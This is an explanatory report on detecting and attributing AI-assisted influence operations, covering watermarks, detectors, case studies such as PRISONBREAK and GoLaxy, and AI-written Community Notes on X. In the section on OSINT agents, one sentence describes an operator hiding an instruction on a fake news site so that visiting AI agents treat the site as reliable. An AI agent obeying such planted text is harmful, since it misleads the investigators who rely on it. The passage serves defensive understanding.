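| Visible or audible faults | That software generated part of a picture, video or recording | Compression and clumsy editing cause similar faults |
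| A detector score | That the content resembles AI output the tool has learned to recognise | False alarms, and models the tool has never seen |
| An analyst's impression | That the item deserves a closer look | Nobody else can repeat it |

An AI company can confirm uses of its tools beyond the posts themselves. GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) reports that Chinese propagandists used ChatGPT to write social media posts and also performance reviews describing this work to their bosses.

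Outsiders can find leaked prompts themselves, as Graphika did on Telegram. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views*, published in March 2026, describes a similar slip, in which video descriptions on at least one channel still contained a chatbot's suggestions for further edits. This shows only that AI wrote those descriptions. DFRLab had separate evidence that the videos used AI, including artificial newsreaders on five channels and synthetic voices on most of the network's output.

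Visible faults can be nearly as convincing. In *We Say You Want a Revolution*, Fittarelli, Scott and colleagues (2025) investigated PRISONBREAK, their name for a network of more than 50 fake X accounts that urged Iranians to overthrow their government. One of the network's videos seemed to show three well-known Iranian singers performing a protest song together. The rapper Toomaj Salehi's neck tattoo appeared twice in one shot and not at all in another, and a crowd slid across the screen as a single block.

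Other faults can be explained without AI. Some of PRISONBREAK's protest videos were older clips that the operators cropped and presented as their own. In others, the sound stopped for a few seconds or came from a different recording. These videos were deceptive, but ordinary editing software would have been enough to make them.

Investigators can also overstate AI use without meaning to. Fittarelli and colleagues write that they could not verify at least nine posts from 13 June 2025, and that AI might have generated some of the videos. A later caption in their report describes at least nine videos from that day as "likely AI-generated".

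### How a watermark works

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from a list of likely candidates. In one common watermark design, the software uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half, then makes the model slightly more likely to choose green tokens. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can check for the watermark by counting the green tokens.

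About half the words in text without the watermark should be green. Suppose a watermarked model chooses green words 75% of the time. The table shows how often unwatermarked text would have at least as many green words by chance.

| | 24 words | 240 words |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 18 green: about 1 in 90 | 180 green: less than 1 in 100 trillion |
| Edited so that half the words return to chance | 15 green: about 1 in 7 | 150 green: about 1 in 15,000 |
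| Translated or completely rewritten | 12 green: more than 1 in 2 | 120 green: more than 1 in 2 |

At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 90, a check of 90,000 unmarked posts would produce about 1,000 false alarms, so a single short post is rarely enough evidence. Combining ten posts from one account gives stronger evidence, provided that the same model wrote all of them and the investigator did not pick the ten that scored highest. Translation is a more serious problem because it replaces every word, and many influence operations translate their material.

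Image watermarks make tiny changes to the pixels, in a pattern that people cannot see but software designed to detect it can recognise. Google adds a well-known example, SynthID, to the output of its own AI tools. Such watermarks can often survive resizing and compression, but heavy editing can remove them.

A provenance record is information attached to a file about which tool made it and how someone edited it. The main standard, C2PA, adds a digital signature so that people can detect later changes to the record. The signature does not prove that a picture shows a real event. Screenshots don't retain the record, and platforms often remove it from uploaded files.

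Both methods need the AI developer's cooperation, and outsiders may also need the developer's software to check for a watermark. An operator who runs an open-weight model can usually turn the watermark off.

### How statistical detectors work

Detectors look for patterns that AI tends to produce without anyone planting them. One method measures how predictable a text is, usually by calculating its perplexity. Suppose a language model gives four successive words probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.25 and 0.2. Their product is 0.01, and their perplexity is the fourth root of 1/0.01, or about 3.2. Four less predictable words, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.01, have a perplexity of about 32. AI text tends to have lower perplexity than human text because models usually generate likely words.

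Most newer detectors are AI models trained on many examples of human and AI writing to recognize which combinations of features separate the two. They give each new text a score, and somebody has to decide how high the score must be for the text to count as AI-written.

Short posts contain too few words for either method to work well. Editing mixes human and machine choices, so an edited post's score may fall between the two. Translation can cause mistakes in both directions. If a Russian employee writes a post and uses software to translate it into German, a detector may correctly recognise the German as machine-made but mislead an investigator who wants to know whether AI came up with the message. A human translator can hide the signs that AI wrote a message.

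A detector's advertised accuracy therefore means little unless its developer tested it on material similar to what is being checked. An investigator checking 20-word Persian posts needs the false-alarm rate for short Persian posts, not for English essays. Fittarelli and colleagues used two online tools, Hive and Image Whisperer, in their analysis but do not report the tools' scores or error rates, so readers cannot tell how much evidence the tools added beyond the visible faults.

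A negative result is weak evidence that a person made something. Suppose half the posts in a network come from AI, and a detector catches 60% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Of the posts the detector clears, 29% would still come from AI. The absence of one company's watermark is even weaker evidence, because the operators could have used another model. It is therefore more accurate to report a negative result as "we found no sign of AI" than as "a person wrote this".

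### From accounts to an operator and a client

Attribution is a reasoned judgement, with a stated level of confidence, about who runs or pays for an operation. Investigators first look for the people who control the accounts, then for the organisation they work for, and finally for its client. Evidence that is strong at one stage may be useless at the next.

Website records mostly help with the first stage. A domain record shows when someone registered a site and through which company. Owners usually hide their names, so investigators look for records made before the names were hidden, or for an advertising or analytics code that appears on two supposedly unrelated sites. A shared code is good evidence of a link because it normally sends both sites' data or income to the same account. A shared server is much weaker evidence, since one server can host thousands of unrelated sites.

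Advertising can reveal more about who is responsible. Platforms' public ad libraries may name the advertiser, but they don't show the card or bank details, and a middleman may have paid for the ad.

An operation's working hours suggest a time zone, and the holidays it observes can narrow the choice of countries, but operators can fake both. According to *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026), each fake persona run by GoLaxy, a Chinese company, keeps to one time zone and posts from one device with a stable internet address. Because the company chooses those hours, they are not reliable evidence of where its staff work.

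Reused assets, such as a logo, a video file or a persona's name, can connect a new campaign to an old one. Recorded Future's *Iran Expands Handala Brand to Physical Threats* (2026) attributed three networks to Iran's Ministry of Intelligence because they overlapped online with Handala Hack Team, a persona already tied to the ministry. This method is reasonable, but if the earlier attribution was wrong, all three new ones are wrong too. Rivals can also copy a known group's branding so that the group gets blamed, a tactic called a false flag.

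Company registers list directors and owners. The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025) found that one GoLaxy director was also a vice president of Sugon, a Chinese supercomputing company. Such a record can establish a business relationship but not who ordered a particular campaign. Investigators usually need leaked documents, former staff or a court case to establish that.

Contractors make it especially hard to identify who is responsible for a campaign. Meta's David Agranovich told reporters that commercial firms hide the client behind a campaign, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers say Israeli government likely behind AI-generated disinfo campaign in Iran*. A firm may also work for several clients, or run a campaign on its own initiative to impress a potential client. Hanhijärvi describes the same difficulty with China, where party bodies, state agencies, companies and individual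 influencers all spread material that supports the government.

Uncertainty builds up along the chain. Suppose that an investigator is 90% sure that certain accounts have one operator, 80% sure that the operator is a particular firm, and 70% sure that the firm was working for a particular ministry. If each figure assumes that the previous step is right, the probability that the ministry was behind the accounts is:

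0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504

The investigator should therefore avoid announcing "the ministry's network", even though each step in the reasoning looks fairly safe. Giving a separate judgement for each step is clearer: "These accounts almost certainly have one operator. The operator is probably this firm. We do not know who paid." Separating probability from confidence also helps. "Likely" describes the chance that a claim is true, while "low confidence" means the evidence is thin and one new fact could change the estimate.

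### YouTube war news without a known owner

DFRLab's YouTube investigation has good evidence of AI use but almost none about who was responsible. It covers 26 channels that published political videos in English and Russian. On 2 January 2026 one of them, Expert News, falsely reported that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the Ukrainian port in Mykolaiv. Other videos summarised real events in the same style, which made the false reports harder to notice.

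Some of the channels were clearly connected. Videos on one channel still carried another's branding, near-identical videos appeared on several, and eight channels stopped posting and resumed at the same times. This suggests a shared operator or at least a shared supplier. DFRLab also counts AI-generated content and news-like names as signs of coordination, but these are much weaker, because strangers who followed the same online course on making money from YouTube could easily produce channels that looked alike.

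The channels' choice of subjects is consistent with a profit motive. In the summer and autumn of 2025 several concentrated on Armenia and Azerbaijan, then moved to Ukraine, and some later turned to Iran. DFRLab thinks the operators may have been testing which subjects attracted the most viewers. A consistent political line across the channels would have been better evidence of a state campaign, but DFRLab does not report one.

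But DFRLab did not prove a profit motive either. It saw advertisements on the videos but could not determine whether the channels received any of the revenue, and YouTube also places ads on channels that get no share. Google's payment records would probably show who, if anyone, earned money. If the owners wanted only advertising income, the network would not count as an influence operation, even though it misled people about a war.

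The figure of nearly two billion views may also include an unknown number from earlier videos that had nothing to do with Ukraine or AI. The channels had more than 1.8 billion views over their lifetimes, over a billion of them on a single channel. The oldest channel dates from 2007, and DFRLab suspects that somebody turned older accounts into content farms in 2025.

DFRLab did not name an operator, so there was nobody to issue a denial. It also reports no response from YouTube, and 23 of the 26 channels were still active on 23 March 2026.

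### PRISONBREAK and the case for an Israeli sponsor

The PRISONBREAK investigators named a likely sponsor, using only evidence from outside X. Clemson's Darren Linvill found the first 37 accounts and passed them to Citizen Lab. The researchers concluded with high confidence that the accounts were fake and coordinated.

They had several independent reasons. The accounts dated from 2023, but 99.5% of their posts came after the start of January 2025. (The report lists one account as joining in February 2025, which may be a typo.) About half had registered with email addresses from the same unusual domain, which X partly hides. At least three quarters of the posts came from X's website, although most people use the phone app. Thirty of 53 profile photos hid some or all of the face.

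The case for an Israeli sponsor depends mainly on the timing of posts made during and just after an air strike. On 23 June 2025, during the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran, Israeli aircraft bombed Evin Prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many political prisoners. Human Rights Watch put the strikes between 11:17 am and 12:18 pm local time. At 11:52 a PRISONBREAK account mentioned an explosion. At 12:05 another posted a video that seemed to show a bomb hitting the prison entrance. News organisations republished it before BBC Persian identified it as fabricated. From 12:36 the accounts told people in Tehran that the area was safe and urged them to go and free the prisoners.

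Fittarelli and colleagues argue that the operators probably prepared the video in advance, and so knew the attack was coming. This is plausible, since the first genuine video the researchers found on X appeared a minute after the fake one. But the fake appeared about 48 minutes after the first strike, which is long enough for someone with a photograph of the gate and a video generator to make a short clip. The researchers accept that a professional team might have done this without knowing about the attack beforehand, though they consider it less likely.

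They then compared three possible sponsors using a method called analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists the evidence, marks whether each item fits each explanation, and pays most attention to the items that conflict with one. Their ten items came out as follows:

| Possible sponsor | Fits | Could go either way | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli government, directly or through a contractor | 10 | 0 | 0 |
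| US government | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Another government | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The method makes the reasoning easy to inspect, but the total for Israel looks stronger than it is. Fluent Persian and skilful use of AI fit all three explanations, so they don't help choose between them. "Prior knowledge" of the attack and the timing of the posts count as two items, although the researchers inferred the first largely from the second. The total also includes the fact that Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, reposted the fake video about an hour after it appeared, but it may simply have fooled him, as it fooled journalists.

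The timing of the posts adds little evidence about who was responsible. The accounts were busiest from about 10:30 am to 6:30 pm Tehran time, which fits an office day in Israel, but also in Moscow and much of the Middle East. Someone elsewhere could also have kept those hours to look Iranian.

The researchers also found links to @TelAviv_Tehran, an openly pro-Israeli account with an AI-generated presenter. They could examine 83 of the accounts that had reshared one of its posts. Seventy appeared to sell engagement, and all 70 had also promoted PRISONBREAK. Two unrelated customers of the same seller could produce that overlap. The timing of the videos is stronger evidence of a link, because @TelAviv_Tehran posted its own AI video of the burning prison four minutes after PRISONBREAK posted one. The researchers had medium confidence that the account and the network at least partly coordinated.

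The table covers only governments and their contractors, which is a larger gap. An Iranian exile group or a wealthy private backer could also want a revolution and follow the war closely. The Israeli newspapers *Haaretz* and *TheMarker* reported that a private body with Israeli government support had paid for a separate Persian-language campaign. According to Dawn's *Israel funded campaigns pushing for return of monarchy in Iran* (2025), their information came from people with direct knowledge of the project. That is better evidence about a sponsor than posting times, but it concerned a different campaign.

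Fittarelli and colleagues acknowledge that they "cannot conclusively attribute" the network, but they consider an Israeli agency or a closely supervised contractor the most likely explanation. Their scale is confusing. They call Israeli responsibility highly likely and US responsibility "medium-high", but the two cannot both be more likely than not if only one government ran the network.

News reports dropped some of the original report's caution. CyberScoop's headline included "likely", but the article's first sentence described the network as "Israeli-backed" without qualification. Dawn wrote that many of the accounts had AI-generated profile photos and became active in early 2024, but the original report describes stock, copied and faceless photos and dates the activity to January 2025.

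Neither X nor Israel had confirmed or denied the findings at publication. The researchers had sent X the list of accounts two days earlier and had received no reply. The Israeli embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to CyberScoop.

Later testimony makes an Israeli sponsor more plausible, because it shows that an Israeli agency had the means to do such work and an interest in it. For *Secret Mossad branch revealed*, Ilnai (2026) interviewed the former head of an influence operations branch that Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, set up in 2021. Ilnai describes online influencers that Mossad created with AI and fictitious social media accounts aimed at Iran.

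The article never mentions PRISONBREAK. It places the main expansion of these tools in the months after the June 2025 war and says that Mossad had not yet made regime change an objective during the war, but PRISONBREAK was already calling for a revolution by then. The difference might be because a contractor or another agency ran PRISONBREAK, or because an official gave a selective account of secret work.

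### What the GoLaxy papers added

A leak can reveal plans and clients that nobody could infer from posts, but investigators have to check that the documents are genuine and then decide whether to believe their claims. In April 2025, a trusted colleague sent Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University a link to 399 pages in Chinese. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* describes how Goldstein used a language model to translate parts of them, then brought in Brett Benson, a political scientist who reads Chinese and was at first "very skeptical".

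The papers came from GoLaxy, a Beijing company that analyses public opinion. An employee unhappy about pay and working conditions seems to have leaked them, according to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025). They describe a "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro, for following political debates, choosing targets and sending them messages. According to the papers, GoLaxy also held profiles of 117 current and former members of the US Congress.

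GoLaxy called the newspaper's information "misinformation". It denied building a bot network or doing any work related to elections or Hong Kong, and said it was an independent business with no ties to any government organisation.

Public records contradict the last part. Ohlberg checked the papers against procurement records, company websites and archived pages. GoLaxy grew out of a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state institution, and GoLaxy's chairman is also deputy director of the institute that housed the laboratory. After The New York Times contacted GoLaxy, it started removing references to its national security work from its website. This looks suspicious, but a company might do the same to protect its reputation.

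State ties do not prove that the government ordered a particular campaign. Former US officials told The New York Times that American spy agencies had information confirming GoLaxy's work with Chinese intelligence, but the information was not published. Defense One (2025) noted that direct government control had not been publicly confirmed.

GoLaxy's denial about bots is harder to judge, because the best evidence against it is the company's own sales material. In scripts for a presentation to leaders of the Academy, GoLaxy and its partner laboratory said that the Ministry of State Security and front-line military units were already using parts of the system. They also claimed to have several hundred humanlike bot accounts on Twitter, Facebook and Telegram. But they had a reason to exaggerate, because they were asking for support. In the same material, they admitted that the team had no state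 project funding yet and was only at the start of a long effort.

Other evidence suggests a less impressive operation. Ohlberg reports that researchers who looked up the fake accounts in GoLaxy's files found that they were at an early stage and showed no sign yet of sophisticated campaigns. The company had trouble creating personas on Facebook and was short of money. US officials saw no evidence that it had run influence operations in the United States.

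The claim about generative AI also went beyond the papers. Most of the dated papers are from 2020, 2022 and 2023. The presentation, which treats Hong Kong's 2020 security law as recent news, does say that the software could reword one text in several ways. But in *The GoLaxy Revelations*, a podcast discussion (Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues, 2025), Goldstein explained that the system designs showed older kinds of neural network. The researchers extrapolated the move to generative AI from partnerships on GoLaxy's website, including one with DeepSeek, an AI company. The New York Times could not tell from the papers whether GoPro had ever generated and distributed propaganda automatically.

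The researchers were bolder in their first public account, an essay that The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) reprinted. They wrote that GoLaxy was "already undertaking such operations", meaning subtle AI-generated propaganda. By May 2026, Benson (2026) was writing more cautiously, in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, that the firm "claims to have worked" for Chinese intelligence and the military.

Goldstein and Benson put the archive online in *The GoLaxy Documents*, so other people can check these judgements. Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese non-profit, used the archive to study GoLaxy's work on Taiwan. The Taipei Times (2026) reported its findings, which include 170 detailed files on Taiwanese politicians and about 23 million household registration records. The newspaper also reported that GoLaxy created at least 100 virtual characters to talk to people in Mandarin, Taiwanese and English. That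 figure may be a target from GoLaxy's project plans, since the plans also call for at least 50,000 news articles and at least 1,000 people in each political category. To show that the characters ever spoke to anyone, an investigator would still have to find their accounts.

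## What AI tools do for investigators and what they replace

Investigators can leave the first pass to AI, as Goldstein did when translating the GoLaxy papers. This helps only if the first pass is good and a person checks it properly.

In *Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis*, Wang, Karwankar and colleagues (2026) studied how people check an AI's labels. They built AI4OSN, a website that collects posts from X, helps users label them and summarises the results. Eighteen people, half of whom had used social media data in academic research, tried it for about 45 minutes each. Participants chose a topic, collected about 50 posts on average and labelled at least 25 as relevant or irrelevant. They then wrote instructions for an AI labeller, compared its labels with their own and changed any they wanted to.

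People usually kept their own labels when the AI disagreed, changing only 16% of them. Their final labels still differed from the AI's on 52% of posts, and choosing between the two possible labels at random would have differed on about half. The study had no correct answers to compare with, so it cannot show who was right, but an assistant that agrees with its user no more often than chance does not save much labelling.

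Poor instructions caused some of the disagreement. One participant searched for posts about mental health, then told the AI to look for posts containing "funds". The models were also old, with GPT-3.5 as the default and two versions of GPT-4 as alternatives, so current ones would probably do better.

The results on confidence are more worrying because a better model might not change them. On a five-point scale, the newcomers' confidence in their labelling rose from 2.0 to 4.1, although they got no feedback during the exercise on whether their labels were correct. Experienced participants' confidence barely changed, from 3.0 to 3.2. The newcomers also ended up closer to the AI's labels, but with nine people in each group that could be chance. Nobody in the trial was looking for an influence operation, and the topics they worked on included pets, cars and the Golden Globes.

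### What AI does at each stage

| Task | What AI systems do | What a person must still check |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Suggest search terms, write collection software, open and read web pages | What the search missed, and whether the pages are genuine |
| Translating | Put posts and documents into the investigator's language | Names, slang, jokes and any passage the argument depends on |
| Sorting by narrative | Label each post by subject, claim or propaganda technique | A random sample of the labels, including posts the AI set aside |
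| Grouping accounts | Find posts with similar meanings in different words or languages | Innocent explanations, and separate evidence of false identity |
| Locating images | Suggest where a photograph comes from, with reasons | Each landmark, against maps and other photographs |
| Checking claims | Search for sources and write a short correction | Whether the sources support it, and whether the post was serious |
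| Drafting | Summarise the evidence and write a first version | Every fact, date and stated level of confidence |

It is hard to assess how well AI tools collect material because researchers have no common test. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies and found no benchmark for comparing systems. It also found that researchers had tested AI agents only in benign conditions. Those tests are a poor guide to work on influence operations, where the people under investigation may have written the pages the agent reads. An operator could, for example, hide an instruction on a fake news site for visiting agents to treat the site as reliable.

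A good translation can also remove evidence. A model translating the "svetofor" post into English, for example, might silently correct the Russian word to "traffic light", and an investigator who read only the translation would miss the clue. Investigators should keep the original next to the translation and ask a fluent reader to check the passages that matter.

### Sorting posts and grouping accounts

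AI can make sorting much faster. In *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection* (Sahitaj, Sahitaj and colleagues, 2025), three people labeled each of 355 Russian propaganda tweets with one of 14 techniques, such as "loaded language" or "whataboutism". They averaged 152 seconds per tweet, and all three chose the same technique only 7.6% of the time.

In a second round, annotators also saw phrases that an AI model had picked out and labelled. The average time fell to 41 seconds, and all three people agreed on 47.9% of tweets. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from 0.12 to 0.59.

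The time saving is probably real but smaller than it looks, because two of the three annotators had already practised in the first round. The rise in agreement is harder to interpret, because people who see the same suggestion will agree more often even when it is wrong. To limit this, the researchers hid the AI's overall label for each tweet. But in tweets with at least three marked phrases, the first phrase's label matched the hidden one 77% of the time, so annotators could often have guessed it. The researchers could have tested whether the suggestions swayed annotators by planting some wrong ones and counting how many the annotators accepted.

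Models that label propaganda without human help make many mistakes. In *Unmasking Propaganda* (2026), GPT-4.1 found 71% of the techniques in the test texts, but only 54% of the labels it gave were correct. *ProBel* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026) used an easier task, deciding whether a passage contained any propaganda technique. The table gives macro-F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1.

| System | Arabic | English |
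|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, instructions only | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5, instructions only | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Small open-weight model trained on labelled examples | 0.76 | 0.74 |

The small model has about seven billion parameters and can run on a good desktop computer. Newer commercial models may now match it, but the result suggests that a group with plenty of labelled examples doesn't always need the most powerful system. A score close to 1 on such data wouldn't mean much, because human annotators also disagree about the right answers.

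Even perfect labels would not identify an influence operation, since elected politicians also use loaded language. Labelling is more useful once investigators have found a network and want to know what it promotes.

Finding the network is harder to test because nobody knows which real accounts are working together. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) avoided this problem by adding AI-written campaigns to a copy of 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the conflicts between Israel and Gaza and between Israel and Iran in 2025. Searches for identical text, shared links and simultaneous posting failed once a campaign reworded its messages, dropped the links or posted them at different times.

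An AI method that compares meaning across languages did better. It found loud campaigns even when they switched language, but it missed quiet ones. It also raised false alarms more often for some political perspectives than for others, so an investigator who relied on it could unintentionally accuse one side's supporters more often.

### Locating and verifying images

In August 2025 Bellingcat, an investigative group that specialises in open-source work, asked 24 AI models to identify where 20 of its staff's holiday photographs were taken, and scored each answer from 0 to 10. Google's AI Mode did best, according to *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, the Global Investigative Journalism Network's reprint of Bellingcat's report. Only AI Mode correctly placed a photograph of a beach hotel and a Ferris wheel in the Dutch town of Noordwijk. Two paid versions of GPT-5 placed it in France.

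GPT-5 also did worse overall than o4-mini-high, the older OpenAI model that had won Bellingcat's test two months earlier. Most models gave at least one invented answer. The test used only twenty photographs, and companies have since replaced all these models, but the result shows why investigators need to retest a tool after every update.

In a remark that Willison (2025) reposted, Bellingcat's Eliot Higgins compared adopting AI tools to swapping a hand whisk for an electric one. The work is the same but faster, and investigators still have to check the result. The comparison is fair for locating a photograph, because a person can usually confirm a good suggestion from the tool in minutes with a map or street-level pictures.

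Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* describes a test in which chatbots identified locations more often than dates, and dates more often than photographers. A wrong location often led to further mistakes. Dates matter because an operation can mislead people with genuine footage from another year, as PRISONBREAK did with old protest videos. The article concludes that models can offer clues but cannot replace fact-checkers.

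### How a Community Note becomes visible

Community Notes, which lets X users attach corrections and context to other people's posts, is the biggest test of using AI to check claims and draft text. It also shows what happens to volunteers when software starts doing their work.

Contributors propose short notes, usually with links to sources, and other contributors rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X does not simply count votes, because a large political faction could then publish whatever it liked. Its algorithm tries to separate a note's general helpfulness from its appeal to one side. In simplified form, it assumes that:

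rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The algorithm estimates all these values from past ratings. If nine in ten left-leaning raters and one in ten right-leaning raters call a note helpful, the note's slant explains most of that pattern, so its helpfulness score stays low. If seven in ten on each side call it helpful, slant cannot explain the support and the score rises. X publishes the note once its score passes about 0.4. In practice this takes at least ten ratings, and about 90% of notes are never published.

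X began admitting AI note writers on 2 September 2025. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the Community Notes team, describes the rules. Members of the public can build an AI writer, which receives lists of posts that users have requested notes on or otherwise questioned. It may propose notes, which X marks as AI-generated, but it may not rate notes.

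A new writer must first pass three checks on its latest 50 notes: at least 95% must have working links, at least 98% must be free of abuse, and another model predicts whether raters will find them helpful. After that, its daily limit depends on its "hit rate", which is the number of notes rated helpful minus the number rated unhelpful, divided by the number of its notes that got enough attention to count. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

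Human contributors face no such limit and would struggle to meet it. Of their comparable notes, 10.4% end up helpful and 9.0% unhelpful, and the difference gives a hit rate of 1.4%. Comparisons between AI and human notes therefore compare software that has passed a selection process with people who did not have to pass one.

In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which contributors edit AI-written notes instead of writing their own. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) explains that Grok, the AI model made by X's sister company, drafts a note, and contributors then rate it and suggest changes.

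### How much AI writes, and how good it is

Within nine months, AI accounts came to write about half of the visible Community Notes on X. In late 2025, eight AI accounts wrote between 5% and 10% of the notes that appeared each day, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Mantzarlis (2025) reported in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* that one of them, "Zesty Walnut Grackle", was already the most prolific contributor on the platform. In the first three weeks of May 2026, the share written by eight AI accounts was 50.3%, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*.

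X's own AI system, the Community Writer, produced 41% of proposed notes in June and 52% of those that raters found helpful, according to Miller and colleagues. Indicator wrote that power was passing to a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers, but these figures suggest that X itself held much of it. The system runs several accounts, so some of the bots that looked like hobbyists' projects in May may have belonged to the company.

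Raters generally like fact-checking notes written by AI. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. Politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The advantage was smaller among raters closer to either political extreme, especially on the right.

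Yet X published only 13% of those AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. Timing explains much of this. AI writers had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The median human note had 51 ratings and the median AI note had 22, and the algorithm gives lower scores to notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, AI notes had an average helpfulness score of 0.21, compared with 0.18 for human notes.

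R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* seems to contradict this. The Washington think tank found that X published 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes between September 2025 and March 2026. But it compared all notes on all posts, even though AI writers had chosen from posts that users had already questioned, while humans could write about anything, including posts that few people would see. Li and Bakker's comparison is fairer and suggests that AI notes have a modest advantage.

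A note rated helpful can still be false, because the ratings show only that people with different views accept it. The AI writers also tend to correct things that need no correction. In half of the "not helpful" ratings that R Street Institute examined, the rater said the note was unnecessary. In one case, an AI writer accurately explained where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke. Li and Bakker found little or no advantage for AI on posts about AI-generated content, where investigators of influence operations would most like help.

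### Are the volunteers leaving?

Volunteers were already losing interest before AI arrived. Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI* reports that between 30,000 and 40,000 people wrote notes each month in 2024, and that the number mostly fell in 2025. Of those who joined in the first half of 2023, 63% were still writing six months later, compared with 44% of those who joined in the second half of 2024.

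AI could speed up this decline by making human notes less likely to appear. The same research compared people whose first note narrowly passed or narrowly missed the publication threshold, and found that those whose note appeared were 5% more likely to write another. The effect is small, but AI writers also add to the number of notes waiting for human ratings. Interviews in *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) suggest another reason volunteers might leave. Some members of other volunteer communities lost motivation when they felt a platform was profiting from their work through a deal with an AI company.

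R Street Institute found that AI had not displaced human note writers up to March 2026. People kept writing between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month while AI output grew. But AI wrote only 12.7% of notes that March, and the study ended before the largest change.

Miller and colleagues argue that AI adds to human work. Among posts with a helpful note in June, 42% had no human note and 30% had no AI note. They take the 42% to mean that people saw no need for an alternative. It could equally mean that people stopped trying, since the Community Writer wrote first on 60% of the posts where it and someone else both wrote notes.

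Their other figures allow a rough check. The number of helpful notes per day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. If AI still wrote at least 52% of them, as in June, then for every 100 helpful notes that humans wrote per day in September 2025, they wrote no more than about 89 a year later. Most of the AI notes therefore added to the total rather than replacing human notes, but human notes probably declined slightly. The earlier loss of volunteers alone could explain a fall of that size.

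This experience applies only partly to investigators. A Community Note corrects one post and needs ten ratings to appear. Many of Operation Overload's posts did not get a single like, so notes on them would be unlikely to get enough ratings. Even if software wrote every note on X, the notes might not reveal that 300 accounts belong together.

### Tasks, jobs and the outside role

AI has replaced some tasks. An investigator with a suitable model no longer has to read 10,000 posts to find the few hundred about one election, and a person who speaks no Persian can get the gist of a Persian channel. The strongest reason to expect AI to replace more is that the time spent per tweet fell from 152 to 41 seconds. But much of the work has moved to checking the AI's output, which can take as long as doing the job by hand when the AI is often wrong. AI4OSN's users disagreed with its labels half the time,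 so they would have gained little from accepting them.

The argument that AI will replace people and budgets relies on cost. The Community Writer produced more than half of the helpful notes in June while using only 22% of contributors' ratings. The R Street Institute estimates that AI writers contributed the equivalent of $577,000 to $3.4 million worth of professional fact-checking over seven months. A funder could easily take these figures as a reason to pay for fewer staff.

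The estimate is too generous. It appears to count each of the 31,464 AI notes as 20 minutes to two hours of paid work, although X published only 5,673 of them. Counting only the published notes reduces the low end of the estimate to about $104,000. R Street Institute values the volunteer time wasted on unnecessary AI notes at $103,500, so there would be almost no net gain at the low end.

The AI notes also depend on paid staff, since they often cite Reuters, the BBC, Snopes and AFP's fact-checkers. If newsrooms cut those jobs because AI can write corrections, the AI will have fewer reliable sources to draw on. None of these studies tracked staffing at investigative organisations, so the effect on their jobs and budgets is unknown.

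Companies could also make outside investigators unnecessary by automating detection with data that outsiders lack. *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (2026) describes an AI agent that investigates business accounts that criminals may have taken over. It can take up to 25 steps, choosing at each one whether to check a page's history, its payment patterns, the timing of its connections to other accounts or the age of the websites it links to. An outside investigator could look up the websites' age but not the payments. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) surveys related systems, including one that finds groups of reviewers by combining the timing of their posts with signs of AI phrasing in their reviews.

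A platform that ran such agents on every suspicious account could find networks faster than any volunteer group. Meta says its behavioural detection still works against AI-enabled operations. If so, outsiders might do better to leave detection to the companies and spend their time on other work.

The main objection is that outside investigators also check the companies. Better detection would not have revealed that Meta was still approving the Social Design Agency's ads, because Meta already knew who the agency was. Companies also see little beyond their own services.

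X now writes most of the corrections on its own platform, a job meant for volunteers, which makes the system less independent. But it has published the Community Writer's code, and people still decide which notes appear. X also releases the notes and ratings, which let R Street Institute and Indicator measure the AI's role. Automated detection of influence operations usually has no comparable public record.

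### What investigators risk

Invented evidence is the most obvious danger. A false location or a nonexistent source can get into a report, and an operation's defenders will then use the mistake to dismiss the rest of it. Investigators can reduce the risk by asking the model for a link or an exact passage with every claim and checking each one. AI summaries need particular care. AI4OSN's users rated its summaries 3.9 out of 5 for accuracy on average, but nobody independently checked the summaries.

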